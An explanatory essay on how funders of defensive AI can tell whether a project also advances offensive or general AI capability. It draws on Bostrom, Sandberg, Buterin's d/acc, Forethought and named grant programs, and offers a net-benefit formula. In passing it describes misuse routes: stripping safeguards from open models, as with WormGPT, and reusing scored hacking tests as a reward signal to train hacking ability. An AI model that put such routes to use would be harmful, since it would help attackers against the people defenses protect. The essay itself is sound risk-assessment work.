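# How to tell whether a defensive AI investment also advances offensive capability

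## What a funder of defensive AI needs to tell apart

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence used to protect people from computer intrusion, fraud, disease, or attackers who use AI themselves. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund it. Attackers can often use the same knowledge as defenders, so funding defense may also strengthen offense. Researchers and funders have proposed several tests to identify in advance which projects carry that risk.

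Suppose a funder who worries about AI-assisted attacks receives two proposals. One would test indoor air cleaning by installing filters in a few hundred classrooms, leaving a few hundred others as they are, and counting respiratory infections in both groups over a winter. The other would train an AI model to find flaws in widely used software so that its maintainers can fix them. Both proposals are clearly defensive in purpose, but the funder also needs to know what each would add to an attacker's capabilities.

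The air-cleaning trial would add almost nothing to offensive capability, and it wouldn't improve any AI model. If it succeeds, doctors and builders will learn how much filtration reduces infection, and someone planning to release an airborne pathogen will learn that filtered rooms make poor targets.

The flaw-finding model is a harder case. A maintainer can use a list of software flaws to repair them, and an attacker can use the same list to break in. The maintainer has to write each repair, distribute it and wait for users to install it, and until they do, the list remains useful to attackers. A model that produces such lists cheaply therefore helps attackers unless something keeps the model, or its findings, out of their hands. A less obvious risk is that training a model to read code closely may make it better at programming in general, which has consequences well beyond security.

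### The ideas that funders act on

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues for developing defenses rather than relying on bans, because governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom named this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He called developments that help offense and defense equally "neutral" from a security point of view, and counted them as an advantage if a responsible country made them. Many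 funders would want a stricter standard, under which a neutral project adds nothing material to general or offensive capability. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers. A funder who agrees with him on that point will not count a general advance in AI as a drawback, but a funder who fears advanced AI itself will.

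Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders, such as governments and philanthropies. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, explains them in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. His example is the permissive action link, a lock that began to reduce the risk of misuse of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute gives the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel. The air filters and the flaw-finding model are both defensive technologies under this scheme, so a funder needs more than the category to decide which of them to fund.

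The other idea is d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) asks for technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power, because he thinks they are often the source of the risk. He covers biological, physical, computer and information defense, with examples ranging from air filtering to formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). He wants tools that are inherently better for protection than for destruction. The criticism he found most compelling was that if very strong AI is only a few years off, speeding up the good technologies will not be enough, and someone must also slow the bad ones.

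Investors now fund defensive acceleration (d/acc). The startup investor Entrepreneur First offers founders a stipend under a d/acc program that 80,000 Hours advertised to its podcast listeners. But Owocki (2026) complained in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published on the website of the public goods funding platform Gitcoin, that nobody had checked which d/acc projects deliver on their defensive claims and which are acceleration in a "defensive mask".

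### Two ways for a defensive project to fail

A project may fail by advancing general capability, which is what an AI system can do across many unrelated tasks, or by advancing offensive capability, which is what helps someone cause harm in the field the project defends. The flaw-finding model might do both, so it illustrates the difference poorly.

Much old software is written in C, a programming language in which a mistake in handling memory can open a security hole. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funds a project called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A different, hypothetical project might train a large language model on a vast number of these translations, scoring each one on whether the new program runs and behaves like the old one. This would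 produce safer code and give intruders no new way in. But the model may well become better at programming of every kind, so the project would fail only on general capability.

The word "alone" needs a caveat, because a general gain can indirectly become an offensive one. A model that programs better will eventually help someone write intrusion tools. In the translation case, any such effect would come through progress in AI as a whole, since the project has taught the model nothing specific to attack.

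Sandberg's chapter also describes the opposite case, a defensive proposal that creates risk without making AI more capable. Researchers have proposed vaccines that a virus would carry from animal to animal, so that wild populations could be immunized cheaply. But knowledge of how to engineer a virus that spreads would also interest someone who wants to start an epidemic, and Sandberg judges that such vaccines "clearly pose biosecurity risks". An AI model that only helped design them would have the same problem. He proposes delivering the vaccine without a virus or, failing that, making sure the virus cannot pass the modification on.

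The distinction matters because the two failures call for different precautions. A funder can address the vaccine problem by changing the design or limiting who gets the results. Neither precaution would help much with the translation project if publishing its training method improved every other coding model.

Foreseeing either failure is difficult. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. But Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. He says anyone could have foreseen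 that better language models would enable new kinds of scam. He warns, however, that his approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI systems that can write, program and plan are surely among these.

A harmful project is more likely to be funded when there are many funders, because only one of them has to misjudge it. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of *n* funders independently makes that mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them funds the project is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten funders and a one-in-ten chance of error for each, that chance is about 65%. Sandberg points out that having many funders is also a strength, since a good project needs only one to see its merits. To reduce the risk, he recommends that funders coordinate, or at least pool what they know.

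### What the International AI Safety Report leaves open

Bengio and colleagues take up the problem in their chapter on resilience, by which they mean a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harms of AI. They begin with how AI can help defenders spot anomalies in computer networks, classify malicious software and speed research on medical countermeasures. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find previously unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

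They warn that building AI for defense "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities" and so shift the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a field. Their leading example is tools that detect software flaws, which may also help attackers find and exploit those flaws. They add that AI that helps a government interpret large flows of data could also be used for surveillance. In biosecurity, they cite one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it.

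The passage shows that informed people take the danger seriously, and it describes a plausible mechanism. But it doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it relies on a single study for biology. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how offensive and defensive capabilities interact is limited, and that many questions about steering the balance toward safety remain open. They leave it to policymakers, investors and researchers to weigh whether a given development brings a net benefit, and they give no procedure for doing so. A funder therefore has weak evidence about both the harm a project might do and the good it might do, since many resilience measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

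### How a model learns

Several of the proposed tests depend on how developers make AI models. A model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. It typically begins with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of data and predicts missing pieces, such as the next word in a text. An algorithm measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that a similar prediction would be more accurate next time. After many repetitions, the parameters capture patterns in the data. Pre-training takes more computing power than any other stage.

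Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on additional data. It costs far less than the original training, and outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, without asking the developer. Bengio and colleagues define fine-tuning as adapting a model to a specific task or making it more useful in general. A team that fine-tunes a model on network intrusions may therefore get a specialist in that task or a somewhat better model across the board. These are quite different outcomes for a funder, who can't tell from the term "fine-tuning" alone which one to expect.

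In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying correct answers. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The generator is the model that produces candidate outputs, such as code, proofs or molecules. The verifier is a program or model that judges whether a candidate is correct or safe. The reward signal is the score the generator is trained to increase, and it can come directly from the verifier.

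In the flaw-finding example, the generator reads a program and marks a part of it as faulty. The verifier runs the program under controlled conditions to check whether that part is faulty. The reward is one if it is and zero if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters to make outputs like those that earned a one more likely, and over many rounds the generator is right more often. When the reward depends on an objective criterion like this one, or like the correctness of a mathematical proof, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

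A defender would normally use a verifier to check finished work and reject what is faulty, but the verifier's scores can also train a generator. The same program may do either job, depending on what its owner connects it to.

### The proposed tests

Seven tests have been proposed for recognizing a capability-neutral project, one that adds nothing material to general or offensive capability. Each relies on a claim about why a project with a certain feature should be safe to fund.

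- The project builds a narrow model, which does one kind of task and little else, and so leaves general capability where it was.
- It depends on defender data, meaning records such as network logs or payment flows that defenders hold and attackers cannot readily obtain, so that an attacker could not build or use an equivalent.
- Its load-bearing component, the part without which the defense stops protecting, is something other than AI, such as an air filter.
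- It produces a verifier rather than a generator, and so judges outputs without creating any.
- Its counterfactual effect on capability is small, because most of whatever it adds would have come about without the grant.
- It has few spillovers, which are gains in capability that a project causes indirectly, outside its own walls, for instance through published methods or the people it trains.
- Its makers release the tool under vetted access, only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

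## What theory says about neutral defensive projects

A funder applies the seven tests to find out whether a project adds to general or offensive capability. Few AI projects add nothing, so the funder also has to decide how much is acceptable. Writers on the subject have defended three standards. Strict neutrality allows no material gain in either kind of capability, however much good the project does. A ratio standard allows some gain if the defensive benefit is large in comparison. A net-benefit standard requires only that the project prevent more harm than it causes.

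Most of this theory comes from AI safety research, the effort to keep AI systems themselves from doing harm. Researchers in that field encountered this problem early, because a technique that makes a model safer often also makes it more capable or easier to sell. Their arguments apply fairly well to defensive projects, though the researchers were thinking more about progress in AI than about attackers.

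### What each standard would reject

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a research agenda posted on the online forum LessWrong, comes close to strict neutrality. One of its three pillars is "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning that safety work should produce as little gain in general capability as possible as a side effect. Its reason is that a large research community cannot safely grow around work that advances capability. A funder who took this view would pay for the air-cleaning trial but refuse to train a language model to translate C into Rust, even if refusing left open thousands of security holes that the translations would have closed.

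*Dual-useness is a ratio*, another LessWrong post, objects to treating dual use as a yes-or-no question. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. The post counts this as both a safety technique and a capability technique, but complains that it does a lot to make models fit to sell and little to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. By the same reasoning, a funder would turn down a project that made scam detection slightly better and language models much better. Anyone writing a grant application faces the same temptation as the people the post describes, who join an AI company to work on safety, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to make a positive story for their acquaintances.

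Ranking projects by the ratio of harm prevented to harm caused can also give a different order than ranking them by net benefit. Suppose one project prevents 10 units of harm and causes 1, while another prevents 100 and causes 20. The smaller project has the higher ratio (10 versus 5), but the larger one has the greater net benefit (80 units versus 9). If a funder could measure both sides in the same unit, any ratio above one would mean a net benefit, and the two standards would disagree only about ranking. But the defensive gain is usually measured in something like fraud cases caught, and the offensive gain in points on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The theory doesn't establish what ratio between those is high enough.

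Forethought, a research organization, takes the net-benefit view in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). It compares the expected benefit of having an application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general arrived later. A funder who reasons this way will accept some gain in general capability when the defense is valuable enough. They may also refuse a project with a high ratio of defensive to general capability gains if even a short acceleration of AI looks very dangerous.

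Whether a defensive project is neutral may also change over time. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that no piece of research is inherently net good or bad, because its effect depends on the other research around it. It illustrates this with a toy game in which a technology unlocks faster when it has stronger links to technologies already unlocked. A list of permanently safe topics would therefore be hard to defend.

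One can accept net benefit as the right aim and still apply strict neutrality as a working rule. The people who estimate a project's benefits are often the people who want to carry it out, and a flat prohibition leaves them less room to argue.

### Hendrycks and Mazeika on capability externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turns the ratio standard into advice that a researcher can follow. A researcher who wants to raise a model's score on some measure of safety can raise that score alone, or can improve the model's general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, so that the safety score rises too. The second approach produces a capabilities externality. The paper describes the effect of such gains on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent model may avoid mistakes but may also do more damage if someone directs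 it to.

Their treatment of truthfulness shows how a researcher can sometimes keep the safety gain while avoiding much of the capability gain. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Accuracy is plainly a general capability, so they advise researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. A funder could ask an applicant to narrow a target in the same way.

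Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves the safety goal and how much it improves scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs, something network defenders also want to do. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better, but they show that a method can improve detection without much gain in accuracy. It is unclear whether benchmarks can separate safety from general capability as cleanly in other areas.

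At minimum, they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability. They suggest that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether, so that safety improves by more than it would have by default. The default matters to a funder because if a model gets better at catching intruders only by becoming more capable overall, the next frontier model will probably bring the same improvement, and the grant will have done little besides speed up general capabilities.

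Some researchers argue that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems require no such advance, and that the rest of the field will supply the capability anyway. This is a good answer for a researcher who is free to choose a topic, but a weaker one for a hospital under attack, which can't choose its problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument, made by some research teams, that they should race ahead of competitors because their motives are the purest. They doubt that anyone can reliably sustain a large lead over the whole field, and they suspect that the effort spent on racing would do no more good than if it were spent on safety research.

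The advice has a gap when applied to defense, because neither measurement covers offensive capability. A narrow model that designed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals would not change ImageNet accuracy and would pass, even if it also advanced offensive capability.

### Net benefit as a sum

A formula can include both kinds of harm:

N = b − a − s·g

Here *b* is the harm that the defense averts, and *a* is the harm the project adds by also helping attackers in the same field. *g* is how much earlier general capability arrives, and *s* is the harm per unit of that time. The values of *b*, *a* and *g* are measured relative to what would happen without the grant. If *N* is above zero, the project does more good than harm, though the funder may still have better uses for the money.

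The two projects in this example and their figures are invented. A service that warns hospitals about fraudulent emails averts $30 million of harm but causes $5 million, because some criminals use it to learn which emails get through. It also brings general capability forward by 0.01 days. The C-to-Rust translation model averts $120 million of harm and gives intruders no specific help, but it brings general capability forward by 0.5 days. If each day brought forward causes *s* million dollars of harm, *N* in millions of dollars is 25 − 0.01*s* for the warning service and 120 − 0.5*s* for the translation model.

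| Harm per day of earlier AI (*s*), $ million | *N* for the warning service, $ million | *N* for the translation model, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (earlier AI is better) | 26 | 170 |
| 0 | 25 | 120 |
| 100 | 24 | 70 |
| 200 | 23 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 15 | −380 |
| 3,000 | −5 | −1,380 |

The break-even value of *s* is (b − a)/g, which is $240 million a day for the translation model and $2,500 million a day for the warning service. Above about $194 million a day, the warning service is the better choice, even though it averts only a quarter as much harm. A strict funder would refuse the translation model at every value of *s* and would still have to decide whether $5 million of help to criminals is material.

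The verdict is fragile. If a funder values the loss from a global catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, and each day of lost preparation raises its chance by one in ten million, *s* is $100 million and the translation model passes comfortably. If each day raises the chance by one in a million instead, *s* is $1,000 million and the model fails badly. Few people could say which probability they believe and justify their choice.

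They may not even agree on the sign of *s*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. It accepts that delaying superintelligence would give people more time to learn how to make it safe. But superintelligence could also reduce most other risks, such as those from advanced synthetic biology, so delay would expose people to them for longer. The paper concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. Bostrom, who listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, might well have given *s* a negative value.

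*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a more recent LessWrong post, gives a reason to think *s* is positive. Some protective work, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or building ways to verify how others use computing power, takes calendar time no matter what tools people have. When AI arrives sooner, all of these projects have less time.

The formula also treats *b* as something that one project earns by itself, but the value of one defense may depend on what other defenses exist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration as a strategy for a world where advanced AI spreads to terrorists. Defense would then have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and they expect some, including biological weapons, to be much easier to make than to stop. If they are right, a perfect defense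 against computer intrusion would do less for human survival than its *b* suggests, because an attacker could switch to another kind of attack. They concede that defensive acceleration may still avoid some risks in practice, and their objection matters little to a funder whose aim is to reduce ordinary fraud.

### Applications that feed back into AI progress

A funder who cannot settle on a value for *s* can look for projects where *s* hardly matters. Forethought separates applications that are peripheral to core AI progress from those whose success would affect how fast AI advances. Its example of a peripheral application is an automated negotiation tool. Such a tool could bring advanced AI closer by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, and therefore expects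 the benefits of a well-chosen application to outweigh any concern about timing.

The other kind includes tools that automate research, since automating one area of research may help to automate another. Forethought says a funder has to weigh the downside of ​​accelerating AI against the benefit of having such a tool. It adds that the benefit will probably be worth it in some circumstances, however much one dislikes earlier AI. The hypothetical warning service looks peripheral, but the translation model doesn't, because people build AI systems by writing code and a model that programs better speeds up their work.

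Forethought accepts some feedback into capabilities when the expected benefit is large enough. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the main paper to which the appendices belong, recommends automating AI safety research, in the hope that this will happen early enough for safety research to keep pace with capabilities research. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* expresses doubt that people can speed up one without the other. Current models are bad at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable where nobody has a correct answer to check against, and the post argues that these weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. It also cites narrow techniques that turned out to have general effects. Training models on logic problems improved their scores on unrelated mathematics, and asking models to think step by step spread far beyond its first uses and led to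 new training methods.

These selected examples show that such transfer happens, but not how often. According to the post, its argument would be weaker if someone showed that a narrow skill had improved in language models through a method useless for anything else. The examples suggest that a funder should consider the technique as well as the application. A negotiation tool assembled from existing models is peripheral, but one that required a new way of training models to plan might not be.

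### Whether someone else would have built it anyway

Even a harmless project may achieve nothing lasting, an objection Forethought raises against its own program. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a foundation pays for a tool, it may displace work that companies would have done, and the tool's progress returns to its old path when the grant ends. Automation may make the same work trivially easy a few years later. The underlying technology may also change, as it did when deep learning made earlier machine translation systems obsolete.

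In the formula, this objection means a smaller *b*. Suppose the hypothetical warning service averts $3 million of harm a month and adds $500,000 of harm. Before counting any effect on general AI, its net gain is $25 million if no equivalent would otherwise have appeared for ten months, but only $5 million if a company would have launched one after two months.

Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to catch up, and that an early tool can be worth having if it arrives at a crucial moment or if its advantage compounds. A funder can also choose work that markets neglect, or work that will be slow to automate because it depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. To guard against obsolescence, Forethought favors projects that bring benefits soon or general work such as curating good datasets over software built around one model.

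The possible time gain depends on the application. Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. The gain may be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for those that markets neglect. It argues that even a small gain can matter greatly if it lets a defense arrive before the attack it counters, when the attack would otherwise have come first. In such a case, most of *b* comes from the few weeks in which the order changes, so *b* does not grow steadily with time saved.

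The replies seem sound, but some are in tension with the advice about feedback. Forethought suggests that a funder could demonstrate an application's value so that companies adopt it, but it also says that attracting companies is one way a peripheral application can speed up AI. Good general datasets stay useful longer than software built for one model partly because more people can use them, and some of those people will be building frontier models.

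A funder also can't use the futility argument selectively. If others would soon have produced the same advance, the grant contributes little to *a* and *g* too. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* criticizes people who call a neglected skill easy to improve but, when asked about side effects, say that AI companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if the skill has little to do with general AI progress, which is the point in dispute.

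### What decides who gains

The size of *a* depends on who ends up using the work and how. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that whether an idea from technical safety research helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) offer a fuller account, the Offense-Defense Dynamics Framework, in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They think most AI technology doesn't inherently favor offense or defense, but that attackers often have the easier task because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

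Their framework has six elements:

- raw capability, meaning how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them
- access, meaning who can use the system as it stands and in how many ways
- adaptability, meaning how easily someone can modify it or transfer its skills to another model
- the way it spreads, including how its makers release it and how easily it fits into other products
- safeguards, both those inside the model and the monitoring of its use
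- the political and legal setting

If the makers of the flaw-finding model run it on their own servers, they can watch for users who submit other people's software. If they publish its parameters, a thief can remove the safeguards, and the model will spread further if it is small enough to run on cheap hardware. Corsi and colleagues give the example of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, whose release made possible WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. They also warn against relying too much on a model's narrowness. AlphaFold does one kind of task extremely well, predicting the shapes of proteins, and they say this ability could help people both discover treatments and design harmful biological agents.

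They single out access as a point of leverage because tight control can limit what even a very capable system does, though it also limits defenders. They see strong safeguards as another bottleneck, one that can hold back attackers specifically, but note that people can get around safeguards more easily on an adaptable system.

Corsi and colleagues then apply the framework to AI and disinformation. A propagandist can modify an open model to remove its filters, and a defender can modify the same model to recognize new propaganda. Broad knowledge also helps both of them. Because the framework doesn't weight its elements, two careful people could apply it to the same project and reach opposite conclusions. It is useful mainly as a checklist of questions about *a*.

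### The values that theory cannot supply

This theory doesn't include measured values of *a*, *g* or *s*. Measuring *a* would require knowing what attackers achieve with the project's results and what they would have achieved without them, and attackers don't report either. Corsi and colleagues leave measurable indicators to future work and suggest simulating attackers and defenders or studying real cases of misuse.

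A funder can try to estimate *g* from the project's share of spending on frontier AI. Benchmarks may show that a model has improved in general, but there is no agreed way to convert two extra points into days. No experiment could measure *s*, because it depends on the chance of events that have never happened. Forethought acknowledges that people disagree about how seriously to take the danger of earlier AI, and that no single answer is likely to satisfy everyone.

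Working backwards from the break-even value is of limited help because that value depends on two of the unknowns. If the hypothetical warning service brought AI forward by a tenth of a day instead of a hundredth, its break-even value would fall from $2,500 million a day to $250 million, almost the same as the translation model's.

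## What funders ask of applicants

In their public documents, the main funders of defensive AI mostly ask whether a project is useful and whether the team can carry it out. Some also try to keep their money from helping attackers, usually by looking at the project's purpose or field. In these documents, the funders do not ask applicants to estimate *a*, *g* or *s*.

### A ban on offensive projects

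In 2023 OpenAI opened a $1 million fund for AI in cybersecurity, awarding cash or credits for its models in increments of $10,000. OpenAI said it would not consider offensive-security projects "at this time". No other program described here excludes offensive work as plainly.

The exclusion depends on a project's purpose, though, so it doesn't address the difficulty with the flaw-finding model or the C-to-Rust translation model, which both have defensive purposes. Both would have been eligible, because OpenAI's own list of project ideas included finding security problems in source code and helping developers move code to memory-safe languages. The rule would have excluded a company that sells break-in tools, but a funder could probably recognize such a company without it.

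OpenAI also wanted grantees to license or distribute their work for maximal public benefit and sharing. Sharing makes sense for a guide to installing security updates, but sharing a flaw-finding model widely would give attackers a copy. Another idea on the list was to collect and label data from defenders to train defensive agents. If a team published that data, attackers could train on it too.

OpenAI has since focused more on who uses its models. In February 2026, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, it shifted the grants toward deploying those models at scale, through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber and $10 million in credits. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a similar program in biology. Selected developers and government partners get free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model that reasons about molecules, genes and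 disease, for defensive work such as designing laboratory protocols or running simulations. Help with protocols could also be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, so the program's safety depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets users.

In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefense, a thousand times the 2023 fund (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). The money will pay for AI tools, training and technical help, first for operators of essential services in the United States.

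### The OpenAI Foundation's choice of fields

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns part of OpenAI, paid out about $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its AI Resilience program, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

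Zaremba describes the risks of AI as a mirror image of its benefits, and notes that tools for faster biological research could also make it easier to create harmful pathogens. But he gives no test for whether the foundation's grants might add to that danger. At the start of October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's website still presented his essay as the latest statement on the program.

His preferences serve partly as a test. In biology he prioritizes "pathogen-agnostic" defenses, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which don't depend on knowing in advance which pathogen will appear. Developing a better mask doesn't require anyone to study how to make a virus more dangerous, and the mask works without AI. However, he also lists medical countermeasures, and an AI model that designs medicines may also be useful for designing harmful molecules. In cybersecurity, he wants to help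 organizations that can't spend as much on defense as large companies. This probably increases *b*, since the market would have served them late or not at all, but it doesn't reduce *a*.

One of the foundation's grants, $17.2 million to SecureBio, is public in some detail. SecureBio looks for new outbreaks by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its *building a three day early warning* promises to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend nasal swabbing to three more cities. Most of the gain in speed will come from better sample transport, automated laboratory preparation and faster data processing rather than new research. SecureBio uses AI to analyze suspicious sequences, but the project is unlikely to advance AI much because its main obstacles are transport and laboratory work.

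The red-teaming, in which SecureBio and outside consultants will search for gaps in the system, is probably the part most useful to an attacker. Until SecureBio closes those gaps, an attacker could use a list of them to avoid detection. The grant's conditions restrict the money to detection work and leave SecureBio free to research, publish and say what it likes, but they don't address this risk. SecureBio says these terms are meant to protect its independence, because another of its teams evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's.

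Other foundations also describe their programs by field. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million initiative to protect systems such as power grids and hospitals, reduce weaknesses created by new technologies, and support their governance. The announcement contains no misuse test either, although many of the intended grantees are think tanks and civil society groups, which rarely train models.

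### Openness as a standard

Buterin's standard of inherently protective tools is closer to a test of offensive capability. In January 2026 he pledged 16,384 ether, the currency of Ethereum, in support of it, then worth about $43 million. ForkLog (2026) quotes him as wanting to build open, secure and verifiable software and hardware for uses including communication, finance and public health. MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Allocates 16,384 ETH* (2026) lists related projects, including open chip designs, air-quality monitoring and encrypted messaging. By the end of February he had sold slightly more ether than he pledged, for about $35 million, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Vitalik Buterin sells over 17,000 ETH for roughly $35 million* (2026).

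Air-quality monitoring easily meets his standard. A secure chip protects an attacker's computer as well as anyone else's, but it gives the attacker little help in breaking into another one. Encrypted messaging meets the standard less clearly, because it hides criminals' plans as well as their victims' messages.

In *d/acc*, Buterin complains that the leading projects in vaccines, hardware and other defensive fields are mostly proprietary, which he thinks damages public trust. Openness lets outsiders check whether a tool is as defensive as its makers claim. But a funder who insists on it can no longer limit access to vetted users. Safety then depends on the tool favoring defense no matter who uses it, which is a reasonable assumption for an air monitor but not for a model that finds software flaws.

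Buterin has also proposed deep funding, a way of dividing money among public goods. Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a given outcome, and by how much. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors didn't make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. He designed it partly to make funding depend less on popularity. But jurors who compare two projects' contributions to computer security aren't asked to subtract the help each project gave to intruders. He could add a question about harm, though the jurors would find it harder to answer.

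Entrepreneur First, which started its program in response to Buterin's ideas, invests in people before it knows what they will build. Under the terms that 80,000 Hours read to its listeners, founders receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, and Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000 in the company. It then spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money. These terms include nothing about misuse. A misuse check at entry would achieve little because there may be no product to check, so the natural time for one would be when Entrepreneur First decides whether to use its option.

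It is unclear what a funder would check for. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity writer Richard Moulange quotes Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, who interprets defensive acceleration "very broadly", as building infrastructure for a future "where our values win". A funder would find it hard to refuse a startup under that definition. Moulange recommends Clifford's article but says it doesn't tell governments and funders what to do.

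### Research that studies attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of funders that pays for research on keeping AI systems from taking harmful actions. Its fund has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI, one of the contributors, says its money doesn't influence the choice of projects.

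UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists five criteria that applicants must pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Applicants must also pass checks on their legal registration and finances, and can fail if they are close to bankruptcy. None of the five criteria mentions misuse. It might still come up when a research sponsor from the institute advises shortlisted applicants, since the advice can cover "potential risks", but the sponsor doesn't sit on the panel that assesses the final application. The funders also decide case by case whether to restrict publication.

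UK AISI accepts projects that investigate new threats, provided the work is relevant to AI safety and could be useful. This is sensible because people who defend against an attack need to understand it, so a simple ban on offensive work would not suit every funder.

The AI Safety Fund supports similar research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund, named 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They were chosen from over 100 proposals and will share more than $5 million. The announcement calls the review "rigorous" but doesn't give the criteria.

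Several of the grants pay for tests of dangerous abilities. SecureBio is evaluating whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Such tests can alert a developer to dangers before a model's release without making the model more capable. But someone who obtained a set of automatically scored hacking tasks could use the scores as a reward signal to train a model to hack better. A funder should therefore ask what the test set measures and who will hold it.

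### The programs against the seven tests

In the table below, "absent" means the public documents discussed here don't contain the test, though a funder may still apply it in private. "Opposed" means the funder asks for something that works against the test. The first row adds the more basic question of whether the funder considers help to attackers at all.

| Test | OpenAI Foundation | Buterin | Entrepreneur First | OpenAI's 2023 grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
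|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Absent | Stated | Implied | Stated, by purpose | Absent | Absent |
| Narrow model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Defender data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Load-bearing part is not AI | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Verifier rather than generator | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent |
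| Small counterfactual effect on capability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Few spillovers | Absent | Opposed | Absent | Opposed | Absent | Absent |
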